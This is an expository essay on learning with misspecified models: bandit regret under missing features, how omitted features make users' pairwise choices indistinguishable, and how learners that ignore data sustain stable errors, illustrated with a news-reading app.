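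The initial error can also be tiny. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) describe someone learning about her ability from successes and failures who underestimates how often people succeed by luck. The surer she is of her ability, the less effort she puts into testing it. At very low effort, ability has almost no effect on success, but she still succeeds by luck more often than she expects, and these extra successes fit high ability better than low. Her belief therefore converges to the highest ability she considers possible, whatever her true ability and however small her underestimate of luck.

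### Thompson sampling with a wrong model

The learners discussed so far take the action that looks best. Many practical systems add randomness so that they keep testing alternatives. In *Thompson sampling*, each round the system draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This works well when the truth is in the hypothesis space.

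Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what happens with two actions and two hypotheses, neither of which need be true. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which hypothesis each action's data favor on average. There are three possibilities:

- **Self-confirming.** Each hypothesis fits better on data from the action it recommends. Beliefs converge to one of the two, and early luck helps to decide which.
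- **Uniform dominance.** One hypothesis fits better whichever action the system takes. Beliefs converge to it.
- **Self-defeating.** Each hypothesis fits worse on data from the action it recommends. Beliefs never converge, and the system keeps switching between the two actions.

All three can happen to the reading app. Suppose it considers only the weights 2 and −3, which recommend the topic feed and the general feed respectively, and starts at even odds. Changes in the tone of the feeds, which the app does not record, are enough to move it from one case to another:

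| Her true average ratings (topic, general) | Case | What the app does in the long run | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Self-confirming | Shows one feed forever, each with probability ½ | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 0.4 | Uniform dominance | Shows the topic feed | 0.4 |
| −1, −2 | Self-defeating | Keeps switching, with the topic feed on ⅚ of days | ⅙ |

In the second row, the weight 2 fits better on both feeds, but it leads the app to recommend the worse one. In the third, the user dislikes both feeds. The app treats a bad rating for the topic feed as evidence that she dislikes her topics, and a bad rating for the general feed as evidence that she likes them. These two effects cancel on average when the share is ⅚.

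In the first two rows, the randomness fades as the app's beliefs settle on one weight, so it eventually stops testing the alternative. In the third row, it never stops testing, but more data do not help it settle on the better feed. Dai and colleagues find the same division into cases for other rules that keep giving both actions some probability. They also argue that, with many hypotheses, a learner is less likely to keep switching among all of them forever, and its beliefs should usually narrow to one or a few.

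### How much the missing features cost

Computer scientists study the same problem as a *bandit*, in which a system repeatedly picks an action and observes only that action's reward. They measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. The average shortfall per round shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to it.

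In a *linear bandit*, each action has d recorded features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Good algorithms then have regret of about d√T after T rounds, regardless of the number of actions. A missing feature adds an error to each action's reward that the weighted sum cannot reproduce. Let ε be the largest such error. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm for k actions whose regret is at most a constant times

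√(d·T·log(kT)) + ε·√d·T·log T

Per round, the first term, which is the ordinary loss from learning, shrinks to zero, but the second term, which comes from the error in the features, does not shrink.

The factor √d appears because the algorithm tests a small set of actions and uses the features to predict the rewards of the rest. Each prediction combines many tested rewards, each of which can be off by ε. A good choice of test actions keeps the combined effect of these errors below ε√(2d). With noiseless rewards, the action that looks best can fall short of the true best by up to about 2ε(1 + √(2d)). For 50 features and an error of 0.01, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.22 after testing fewer than 300 actions, regardless of the catalogue's size.

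In the worst case, a much better guarantee would require testing nearly every action. Lattimore and colleagues adapt a construction by Du and others in which a huge number of actions have feature vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. If the weights equal one action's feature vector, the weighted sum gives that action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward within ε of zero. The true rewards could therefore be 1 for that action and exactly 0 for all the others, and the weighted sum would still be within ε of them. Testing an action with zero reward only rules out that action, so finding the one with reward 1 takes tests of about half the actions on average. Many feature sets require fewer tests.

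No algorithm can avoid the permanent loss in general. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves that for some sets of features, every algorithm has regret of at least order ε·√d·T on some problem. This lower bound matches the bound above up to logarithmic factors.

A single action whose reward doesn't fit the features can be enough to make a learner fail. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) considers any algorithm that achieves the usual d√T regret on every truly linear problem. On a linear problem with about √T actions, such an algorithm can take inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it takes at least one of them only a handful of times. If that action's reward were instead high enough to make it the best, the algorithm would still hardly ever try it, so with substantial probability it would behave as before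 and miss the best action in nearly every round. The algorithm is efficient on linear problems because it rules out actions without trying them much, which is unsafe if the features leave something out.

The loss is not always permanent, because a large enough gap between the best action and the rest can outweigh the errors. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) puts the threshold at an error of about the gap divided by √d. With larger errors, regret on some problems grows linearly until the number of rounds roughly equals the number of actions. After that, a system can do well by ignoring the features and learning each action's average reward separately.

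The system's designer would need to know when to ignore the features. Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that first tests whether rewards are linear and, if not, ignores the features. Its regret on N actions over T rounds is then about √(NT), but it works only if the deviations from linearity are large and affect most actions. A test on a sample of actions would probably miss a single action that deviates. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that knowing the model is wrong, without a limit on how wrong, is effectively the same as having no model.

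### What exploration can repair

If the same few actions are available every day, the app can find the best one by exploring, even though it never records tone. It can keep a separate average for each feed and, by showing both often enough, learn that they average 2 and 3. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Partially Observable Features*, do this more efficiently for long lists of actions. They add artificial features to cover patterns that the recorded ones cannot express, and use an estimator that limits the damage from hidden features. The method's regret is of order √((d + d_h)·T), where d_h reflects how much the hidden features add to the pattern of rewards.

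For the two feeds, the artificial feature is a constant. The app would fit rating = 2.5 − 0.5 × topic match, which gives exactly 2 and 3. It would then show the general feed, which is the right choice and solves its regret problem. But the app would still be wrong about what she likes, because the fitted weight on topic match is −0.5 and the true weight is 1.

A system can sometimes also recover features that are missing only some of the time. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain, 2026) studies a system that sees each feature of each action with probability p. In general, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. But if the features follow a few underlying patterns, the system can learn those patterns from the entries it sees, fill in the missing ones and reduce regret to order √T. The part of the bound due to missing entries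 grows as 1/p², so halving p quadruples that part. If the app never records a feature, this method has no entries for that feature to learn from.

News articles are also new each day, so the app cannot learn a separate average for each one before it has to choose. In the previous section's catalogue, calmness has a variance of 0.75 among articles with the same topic match. Two such articles have identical recorded features, so the app can only guess between them. It loses an average of about 0.98 rating points per choice compared with someone who can see the tone, and exploration does not reduce this loss.

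## When choices cannot reveal an omitted feature

If an app does not record tone, a user's pairwise choices may give the designer no sign, such as a poor fit to the model, that a feature is missing. Two users who value different things can produce indistinguishable data even if a calm tone is only moderately correlated with topic match.

### Two users who make the same choices

Suppose the app shows its user pairs of articles and she picks one from each pair. Let d₁ be the first article's topic match minus the second's, and let d₂ be the same difference in calmness. Across the catalogue, both differences are jointly normal with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Every pair consists of new articles, and the app records only d₁ and the choice. Now compare two users:

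- User A cares only about topics. She picks the first article if d₁ + noise is positive.
- User B also cares about tone. She picks the first article if d₁ + 2·d₂ + noise is positive.

In both cases the noise is normal with variance 1 and is drawn independently for each choice. User A therefore picks the first article with probability Φ(d₁), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

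For user B, calmness splits as it did for the ratings, into d₂ = 0.5·d₁ + u, where u has variance 0.75. Then

d₁ + 2·d₂ + noise = 2·d₁ + (2u + noise)

The bracket again has variance 4, so its standard deviation is 2. User B therefore picks the first article with probability Φ(2·d₁/2) = Φ(d₁), the same as user A. The correlation between topic and tone doubles the apparent weight on topic match, but the rest of her concern for tone doubles the apparent noise, so the two effects cancel.

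The two users can still disagree sharply about a particular pair. If the first article is one unit better on topic and one unit less calm, A picks it 84% of the time and B only 16%. If it is instead much calmer than the second, B picks it more often than A does. These differences cancel over all pairs with d₁ = 1, where both users pick the first article 84% of the time. The app cannot tell whether the first article in a pair is the calmer one, so it cannot detect the disagreement.

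Since every pair is new, the choices are independent given the recorded features, and any sequence of choices is equally likely from A and from B. This makes the two accounts observationally equivalent. If the app considers both and starts at even odds, the odds stay even. The noise level can be a warning sign for some robots, but it doesn't help here because the app estimates the same level for both users.

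### How much depends on the numbers

The correlation of 0.5 makes the arithmetic tidy, but the problem does not depend on it. If the correlation is r, user B picks the first article with probability Φ(k·d₁), where

k = (1 + 2r)/√(5 − 4r²)

At r = 0.4, for example, k is about 0.86, so B's choices match those of a user who cares only about topics and gives them a weight of 0.86. Whatever the correlation, some user with no interest in tone would produce the same data.

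In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) goes through the derivation for an omitted variable that is unrelated to the recorded ones, and points out that this variable must be normally distributed for the probit model to remain exactly right. For omitted variables that are correlated with the recorded ones, *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) notes that the correction in a probit model depends only on the omitted variables' weights and on how much they vary once the recorded ones are fixed.

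With logistic noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the match is only approximate. Cramer simulated 3,000 choices at a time from a logit model in which a recorded variable, a hidden variable and the noise all had the same variance. Leaving out the hidden variable lowered the estimated weight on the recorded one from 1.00 to 0.66, while the simple rescaling formula predicts 0.70. When the hidden variable took only two values, the estimate fell to 0.61. But the estimated average effect of the recorded variable on the probability of a choice was the same with and without the hidden one.

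With enough data, a test could detect that the curve has the wrong shape. Suppose that among pairs with the same d₁, the leftover tone u is either +0.87 or −0.87, with equal probability. At d₁ = 0.5, user B now picks the first article 61% of the time instead of 69%, and no probit curve fits her choices at every d₁. But a user who cares only about topics would also produce this curve if the distribution of her noise had two humps instead of one. The designer could infer from the misfit that either the noise model or the feature set is wrong, but not which.

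Numerical ratings have a similar problem. RESET, a standard check on linear models, adds powers of the model's predictions and tests whether they improve the fit. Wooldridge (2011) argues in a mailing list reply, *Interpretation RESET-Test*, that this checks only the shape of the relationship and should not be expected to find omitted variables. If average calmness rises in a straight line with topic match, then the average rating does too, and no curve in topic match can fit that average better than the line. With enough data, the test rejects the model no more often than it would reject a correct one.

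Wooldridge also describes a case in which adding the missing variable makes a model fail the test. Suppose that ratings depend on calmness and its square, and that calmness is independent of topic match. The model passes the test while calmness is missing. If the designer then adds calmness as a simple weighted term, the new model fails, although it is closer to the truth than the old one.

### What does separate them

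A change in the catalogue would separate A from B. Suppose the correlation between topic match and calmness becomes −0.5, as it did when the outlets turned shrill. Then d₂ = −0.5·d₁ + u, and the sum that decides B's choice is

d₁ + 2·d₂ + noise = 2u + noise

The d₁ terms cancel, so B picks each article half the time whatever its topic, while A still picks the first with probability Φ(d₁). To distinguish them with average log odds equivalent to 100 to 1, the app needs about 24 choices if the user is A and about 15 if she is B.

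This works if the app has the information that the user is either A or B. If the app fits only a weight on topic match, that weight will drop from 1 to 0, as it would if she had lost interest in her topics that week. If the weight dropped for thousands of users at once, a change in the articles would be the more likely explanation.

The app could also show the same pair twice. Take pairs with equal topic match, so that d₁ = 0. User A then has nothing but noise to go on, so she repeats her first choice 50% of the time. For user B, the difference in tone stays the same while the noise is fresh. Of the total variance of 4, tone contributes 3, so the two sums that decide her choices have a correlation of 0.75. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation c have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, which gives

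1/2 + arcsin(0.75)/π ≈ 0.77

User B therefore repeats her choice about 77% of the time. With fifty such pairs, A would repeat about 25 choices and B about 38. A cutoff of 32 would misclassify either user less than 4% of the time. Pairs that differ in topic match also help, but slightly less. At d₁ = 1, A repeats her choice 73% of the time and B 86%.

Showing the same article in several pairs helps even if no pair is repeated exactly. Suppose the app pairs one article with each of two others, and all three have the same topic match. For A, the two results are independent. For B, a calm article tends to win both comparisons and a shrill one tends to lose both, so the results agree about 62% of the time. The app can use this pattern only if it stores which articles it showed, not just their topic scores.

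None of these checks identifies the missing feature. B's consistent choices could be due to the tone, the photographs, the length or the author. And if A remembers her first answer and sticks to it, she will look as if she cares about something the app does not record.

### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general result of this kind that does not assume normal distributions or weighted sums. They study a question with two options that many people answer anonymously, once each. Every person has a stable type Z, and would answer +1 for the first option, −1 for the second or 0 for neither, if the form allowed it. A zero can mean a tie, a refusal or a feeling that the options are not comparable. Let m(Z) be the average answer of type Z, and a(Z) the probability that this type answers zero. Three quantities then describe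 the question:

- μ is the average of m(Z), which measures how far people lean towards the first option overall.
- τ is the variance of m(Z), which measures persistent disagreement between types.
- α is the average of a(Z), the share of answers that express no strict preference.

The same mathematics covers a single user who sees many pairs of articles. All pairs with the same d₁ count as one question, Z is the hidden difference in tone, and drawing a new pair corresponds to drawing a new person. The value of τ is positive for User B because her average answer depends on Z, and zero for User A because hers does not. Saravanan and colleagues allow this kind of reading, since they let Z stand for any persistent hidden context.

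When the form demands a choice, they assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin. The first option then wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the data reveal μ. They reveal nothing else. The values of τ and α that are compatible with the data are exactly those for which

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

These limits follow because the strength of a type's lean, |m(Z)|, cannot exceed its share of strict answers, 1 − a(Z). Averaging this over types gives the limit on α. Since m(Z)² is at most |m(Z)|, the average of m(Z)², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α, and this gives the limit on τ.

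Every combination inside the limits is also possible. τ is zero if everyone has the same type, and it reaches its maximum if each type always gives the same answer. Mixtures of these two cases produce all the values in between.

If 70% of answers favor the first option, for example, μ is 0.4. The share of people without a preference can then be anything from 0 to 0.6. If that share is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84.

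The range of possible explanations is widest at μ = 0. Suppose the app's user picks the first article in half of all pairs with equal topic match. Her preferences may change from moment to moment (τ and α both 0), she may always pick the calmer article (τ = 1), or she may never have a preference and click because she has to (α = 1). An engineer would want to average out the noise in the first case, look for a missing feature in the second, and stop asking her to choose in the third.

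The engineer cannot determine which case she is in by analyzing the forced choices. If two possible worlds give the data the same distribution, any test is as likely to give a particular result in one as in the other. Its error probabilities in the two worlds then add up to at least 1, so in at least one world the test has a 50% or greater chance of being wrong, regardless of the sample size.

### Repeats and an abstain button

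Asking the same person twice reveals τ. If the two answers Y₁ and Y₂ are independent once Z is fixed, the average of their product for a given type is m(Z)², and so

τ = E[Y₁·Y₂] − μ²

For user B at d₁ = 0, the product is +1 in 77% of cases and −1 in 23%, and μ is zero, so τ is about 0.54. This means that two of her choices disagree 50% of the time when they are on different pairs and 23% of the time when they are on the same pair. The difference between these two rates is always half of τ.

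Steinhardt and Evans describe a version of the problem in opinion polls. If a candidate's support rises by two points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her. Interviewing the same people twice would show which happened. They expect much of the data on human behaviour to consist of short snapshots of many people, because few services follow one person closely for long.

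An abstain button reveals α, since people without a preference can now say so. It does not reveal τ, so it may not separate A from B. Suppose a user abstains whenever the sum that decides her choice is too close to zero. At every value of d₁, B's sum has the same distribution as twice A's. If B abstains when her sum is within 1 of zero and A when hers is within 0.5, they abstain equally often, and the app still cannot tell them apart.

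The button also protects the estimate of μ. The fair coin assumption may be too optimistic, because in practice people with no preference may tend to click on whichever article comes first. Suppose half of the answers come from people with no preference, who click on the first article 80% of the time, and the rest split evenly. The first article then wins 65% of the time, although people do not prefer it overall. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the size of this bias is unknown, forced choices no longer determine even μ.

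For A and B at d₁ = 0, about 480 repeated pairs and 1,920 single choices guarantee an estimate of τ accurate to within 0.27, with a probability of at least 95%. That is accurate enough to place each user on the correct side of a cutoff halfway between their values of τ. The guarantee requires far more data than the fifty pairs above because it holds for any distribution of types.

Their experiments use only synthetic data built from the proofs. They simulated the three cases that call for different responses and matched the forced choices across them. With forced choices alone, a decision rule performed near chance. Repeated questions identified the case with persistent disagreement, the abstain option identified the case with many missing preferences, and only using both recovered all three. These simulations check the mathematics and the estimators, but real people may remember their answers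 or use an abstain button inconsistently.

### Choosing among three options

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) found another limit on pairwise choices in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, which applies when users have different tastes. Suppose the system now records tone, and half of users like calm articles while the other half like lively ones equally strongly. If each user makes one choice, every article wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared about tone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that anonymous choices do not determine the average reward across users either, which matters for language models trained on pooled preferences.

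Choices among three articles can distinguish users with opposing tastes from users who don't care about calmness. Suppose the articles have calmness −1, 0 and 1, and users follow the noisy-choice model, half with a weight of 3 on calmness and half with a weight of −3. Users then choose the middle article about 5% of the time and each of the other two about 48% of the time. If nobody cared about calmness, they would choose each article a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that, with enough users, choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires the features to vary freely around zero, users' tastes to be unrelated to the options they see, and extreme tastes to be sufficiently rare.

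Pairwise choices can also be enough if each user makes many of them and the pairs vary in every recorded feature. But the number of choices per user has to grow with the number of weights in the reward model, which makes this impractical for large models.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Offering three options instead of two raised their method's accuracy from 52% to 58% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55% to 58% for the other. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Even with three options, the method was less accurate than models trained with the true personality labels, which reached between 71% and 77%.

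The theorem also assumes that the relevant features are recorded. It concerns how much different people value those features, so it does not help the app discover tone. Users A and B stay indistinguishable even if they choose among three articles or rank twenty. Suppose each article has its own noise with variance 0.5, so that the difference between two articles has variance 1 as before. For B, each article also has its own leftover tone, independent of the others. The totals that determine her ranking are then distributed like A's totals multiplied by 2, and doubling every total does not change the order.

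Measures of how strongly someone prefers an option might add information that their choices lack. Hüllermeier (2025) notes that a binary choice shows only the direction of a preference, while response times and agreement between annotators can indicate its strength, though both are noisy and depend on other things. User B might answer quickly when two articles on the same topic differ sharply in tone. But a fast reader who cares only about topics would also answer quickly, so the app would have to know each user's usual speed.

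### Accurate predictions and hidden values

The app predicts B's choices from topic match as well as anyone could, but it is wrong about what she values. Steinhardt made the general argument in 2017. In models of choice, the inputs affect a hidden variable, such as the value a person places on each option, which in turn affects the choice. An analyst typically fits the model to predict choices well, then uses it to estimate the hidden variable. If the model is wrong, there is no guarantee that the variable labeled "value" matches what the person values.

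A model that maps inputs directly to choices, with no hidden variable, can make the same predictions. Economists call such a model a reduced form. Good predictions support the mapping as a whole, so they cannot show that the app is right about what happens between the inputs and the choices.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. Economists need such predictions when they design timber auctions. They infer from past bids how much bidders value the timber, then use these values to predict bids under new rules. A model that predicts well in every situation that could arise must be right about every aspect of a person's values that would affect her actions in at least one of them. The catalogue with a correlation of −0.5 is such a situation for A and B.

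Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes the situations that did not occur. An omitted feature makes this harder, because an editor who does not suspect that tone matters has no reason to catalogue such situations.

A commenter on the post blames the data rather than misspecification. Too little data can mislead even a correct model, but the commenter thinks that plentiful data can fail to identify hidden variables only if the model is wrong. The example of A and B contradicts this. If the app adds B's account to its hypothesis space, the model is no longer misspecified, but no number of single choices from the original catalogue can show which account is right.

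### Features that seldom matter

Even when a feature can be learned from data in principle, it may take an unrealistic amount of data. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong model would then fit her actions better.

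One objection is that someone who understood a person's goal could also predict finer details of her work, which should favor the right account of that goal. One reply is that this expectation has failed before. Simple language models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to think that language has such structure.

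Suppose the app offers each story with two headlines, one calm and one lively, and the user picks one. She prefers one kind of headline only when the story is about illness, as 1% of stories are, and she picks that kind for 60% of them. For all other stories, she picks at random. The app must learn which kind she prefers, with an error probability of at most 5%.

If the app records both the subject of the story and the tone of the headlines, it needs about 65 of her choices on stories about illness. Only about 1% of stories are about illness, so about 6,500 stories have to come up before the app has enough choices, but it can skip the stories on other subjects.

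The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) offers a lower bound for cases like this, but its argument needs repair. It compares two worlds in which opposite actions are best in a small share s of contexts. People's answers favor the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Because the better action is also reversed, the answers have the same distribution in both worlds, and no amount of data could separate them. The paper's formula incorrectly implies that the two distributions differ.

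The formula does hold if answers favor the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds. In that case, after n contexts have come up, the probability of picking the wrong world is at least

¼·exp(−n·s·κ), with κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

For the headlines, s is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, so κ is about 0.081. Any method therefore needs at least about 2,000 stories to reach a 5% error rate, which is consistent with the 6,500 above. The lower bound on the error rate shrinks to zero as n grows, so it does not support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. The paper proposes simulations but reports no results.

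According to the formula, a feature that matters ten times less often requires ten times as many stories, which is about right if the app can recognise the stories where it matters. If it cannot, it has to pool all her choices. Across them, she picks the calm headline 50.1% of the time if she prefers calm and 49.9% if she prefers lively, and telling these apart takes about 680,000 choices. The number needed grows with 1/s² instead of 1/s, so a feature that matters ten times less often requires a hundred times as many choices.

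If the app does not record the tone of the headlines either, and shows them in random order, she chooses each position half the time whatever she prefers. Single choices then cannot even show that she has a preference. Repeated choices still can, but here τ is only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004.

| What the app records | What it can find out | Data needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and tone | Which tone she prefers | 65 choices, from about 6,500 stories |
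| Tone only | Which tone she prefers | About 680,000 choices |
| Neither, with each pair shown twice | Whether she has any hidden preference | About 68 million pairs |
| Neither, with single choices | Nothing about tone | No amount is enough |

A stronger preference would take fewer pairs to detect. If she always picked the headline she preferred when a story was about illness, τ would be 0.01 and the number of pairs needed would fall from 68 million to about 108,000. That is still far more than one reader could answer, so the app would have to pool answers from many users, whose choices would also differ for reasons other than tone.

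## When the evidence exists but the learner discards it

User B's single choices could not show that she cared about tone, because they were equally likely if she did not. In other cases the record contains the evidence, but the learner ignores it because it is irrelevant under the learner's model. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) develops a theory of when people notice such mistakes. The theory covers only errors that full attention to the data would expose, so it excludes cases where competing accounts predict the same data.

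### How an error escapes notice

The theory starts with someone whose prior assigns zero probability to the truth but who otherwise makes no mistakes. She updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best to her. She also chooses which distinctions in the record to keep. Her choice is a *sufficient attentional strategy* if, under her own model, she expects to do no worse than if she used the whole record. It is *minimal* if she expects that dropping any of the distinctions she kept would make her do worse.

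As the record grows, the theory compares two probabilities of the data she noticed:

P(noticed data | her model) / P(noticed data | true model)

If this ratio has some chance of falling to zero, her error is attentionally unstable, and she will eventually see that another explanation is far better. Otherwise the error is attentionally stable.

The paper's main example is a cold medicine, to which we can add some numbers. Suppose a quick recovery is worth $20 to a patient, and the medicine costs $4 but does nothing. Half of all colds end quickly with or without it. The patient is certain that only 10% of untreated colds end quickly, but she is unsure about treated ones. She therefore keeps track of her treated colds and learns, correctly, that half of them end quickly. She credits the medicine with the difference of 40 percentage points, which is worth $8 to her, so she buys it for every cold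 and loses $4 each time.

She could easily find out that she is wrong, because the theory assumes that she can also observe untreated colds, for instance through an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice. Twenty untreated colds would, on average, favor the true rate over hers by about 27,000 to 1. But she doesn't count them because she thinks she already knows their rate. The treated colds fit her model well, and the ratio for them never drops below the prior probability she gave to the correct rate of 50%. Unlike her, a learner in a self-confirming equilibrium has no data on the actions it avoids.

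Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also prove that someone who follows a minimal strategy never notices events she thought impossible, since she sees no use in telling them apart from possible ones. She need only ask each day which action is best and can ignore everything else.

### Which errors last

Some errors are stable whatever the person wants, at least when the situation is the same every day and payoffs don't depend on the past. Others last only if her goals never make her look in the right place. The table adapts the paper's medical examples:

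| What she believes | What is true | Stable whatever her goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Colds end quickly only with medicine | Half of untreated colds do too | Yes |
| A drug works equally well for every infection | It works only for some | Yes |
| Untreated colds end quickly either 1/8 or 1/4 of the time | They do so half of the time | No |
| An oil sometimes makes people ten years younger, but she is unsure how often | It never does | No |

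In the first two rows, under her model, she can learn nothing from untreated colds or from the type of infection, so she has no reason to track them, whatever her goal. In the last two, she has a question that, under her model, the data can answer. If the answer matters to her, she will keep count, and the count will match none of the answers she considered.

For the same reason, categories that are too coarse tend to last and categories that are too fine do not. Suppose the reading app puts all sports articles in one category. The user clicks on 80% of cycling articles and 20% of football articles, and the two sports come up equally often at random. The app needs only the total number of clicks to estimate her interest in sport. It finds a rate of 50%, and nothing in that total suggests that the category should be split. Now suppose the app is instead certain that she likes sport more on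 some days of the week than on others, but doesn't know which. It has to keep a separate count for each day, and when the rates all come out equal, it has evidence against its model. (If its model had allowed for equal rates, it would simply have learned that the day makes no difference.)

An error is therefore more likely to persist when the learner is certain than when the learner is unsure. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which participants made the same kind of prediction many times, with feedback. Those who were told some of the relevant probabilities were less likely to correct their mistakes than those who had to work the probabilities out from the data. Something similar may explain why outside consultants catch errors that insiders miss. A consultant who doesn't know whether demand in an industry is high or low has to study the sales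 figures, and may discover in the process that the firm is wrong about something else.

How much an error harms someone does not determine whether she will notice it. She decides which data to track by how useful she thinks they are, so she ignores data she thinks are useless, even if they are valuable. For any wrong model of this kind, the paper shows how to construct a situation in which the error is both stable and harmful. Larger errors can even be harder to notice. An employee who knows she sometimes forgets to submit travel receipts, but underestimates how often, may put them on a to-do list and be shocked to find them still there a year later. If she believed she never forgot, she would not keep the list and might not discover her error.

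### A system that stores only its own features

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues write about people, so applying their theory to software extends it, but the reading app fits it closely. Suppose again that the app discards the articles' text and stores only the difference in topic match and which article the user picked for each choice. Under the app's own model, this summary is sufficient.

If the user is B, the stored data look exactly like A's, so the ratio never falls to zero. The discarded text would expose the error quickly. If someone compared the user's choices with the tone of the articles, about 14 choices between articles on the same topic would give average log odds equivalent to 100 to 1 for the true account over the app's.

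The app's error belongs in the same category as the neglected type of infection in the table, so a different goal would not reveal it. Even an app paid to label each article's tone would have no reason to check whether tone predicted the user's choices.

People who rely on the app may also be less likely to notice the error. The paper proves that every error becomes stable if a person can hand her decisions to a procedure that follows her model's recommendations, because she then needs to notice only that she is using the procedure. An editor who picked articles by hand would have to read them, and might notice that the user kept skipping the angry ones.

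### Zero probability, free archives and gorillas

The theory assumes that the learner gives the truth a probability of exactly zero and that she attends to anything that might prove useful. If she gave the truth even a tiny positive probability, she would eventually notice her error. The two assumptions together are meant as a simplification. If attention has some small cost, a learner who gives the truth a very low probability will ignore the data too. Suppose the app's owner thinks there is one chance in a million that tone matters, and that knowing about it would then be worth $1 million a year. The expected benefit of tracking tone is $1 a year, which may not cover the cost of storing the data.

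The theory also assumes that the learner can go back to any past data without effort. This makes the result stronger, since the error survives even with a complete archive. Access to an archive can make errors harder to notice. Someone without one, who knows she will forget the details, may write down more than she needs today in case it becomes useful, and may learn something by accident. For software, the archive matters mainly to whoever investigates later. An engineer who suspects that tone matters can test the idea in an afternoon if the app's owner kept the articles and the choices, but she will have to collect new data if only the topic scores remain.

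The assumption that people can ignore everything that is irrelevant under their model is less realistic. Some things are hard to miss, and the authors concede that minimal strategies may require an implausible ability to ignore data. But people miss more than one might expect. In one study they cite, many radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to see a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The authors add that noticing a single odd event is rarely enough, because these errors show up only in statistics collected over time. The objection is weaker for software, because a program that never reads the column for tone will not notice it by accident.

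### Comparing the model with a rival

The patient never compares her model with another one. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a learner who does, and who pays attention to all the data. She starts with one model and has one rival to compare it with. After each round she calculates the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the initial model. Each probability is averaged over the model's hypotheses, weighted by their priors. She switches to the rival if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α.

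Whether a wrong model survives depends on the behavior it leads to. Ba adapts an example from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack in which someone is wrong about her own ability. An artist with a talent of 1 sells work in a market with a demand of 2, and his average revenue is (effort + talent) × demand. Effort can be 0, 1 or 2. An effort of 1 costs 1.5 and an effort of 2 costs 5, so the best effort is 1, with an average profit of 2.5. The artist is certain about his talent and tries to learn the demand.

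If he thinks his talent is 0, he never settles on a level of effort. At an effort of 1 he earns 4, concludes that demand is 4 and raises his effort to 2. He then earns 6, concludes that demand is 3 and goes back to 1. No single level of demand explains both results, so he will eventually switch to a rival model that includes the truth. If he thinks his talent is 2, he can end up making no effort. He then earns 2 and concludes that demand is 1. At that level of demand, making no effort is his best choice. His model now predicts his revenue perfectly, so the correct model cannot predict it better, and he may go on losing 0.5 per round forever.

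Ba proves that this holds in general. A model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only this model has some chance of reaching and never leaving. Without such an equilibrium, raising α does not let the model persist against every rival. Even a rival whose predictions are each only slightly closer to the truth can replace it.

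The learner must also have enough initial confidence in the right part of her wrong model. Let π be the prior probability of the hypotheses that predict the equilibrium outcomes exactly. The current model then gives the data at least π times their true probability. For any rival, the probability it gives the data divided by their true probability has an expected value of at most 1. An inequality due to the mathematician Ville implies that such a ratio ever exceeds a level η with a probability of at most 1/η. As long as the learner keeps to her equilibrium actions,

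chance of ever switching ≤ 1/(π·α)

Ba mentions a threshold of 20 as a statistical convention for strong evidence. With this threshold and π = 0.5, the learner has at least a 90% chance of never leaving her wrong model. In general, π must be at least 1/α, which is 5% here. A simple wrong model can meet this condition more easily than a complicated correct one. If the correct model spreads its prior evenly over 100 hypotheses and only one fits, π is 1%.

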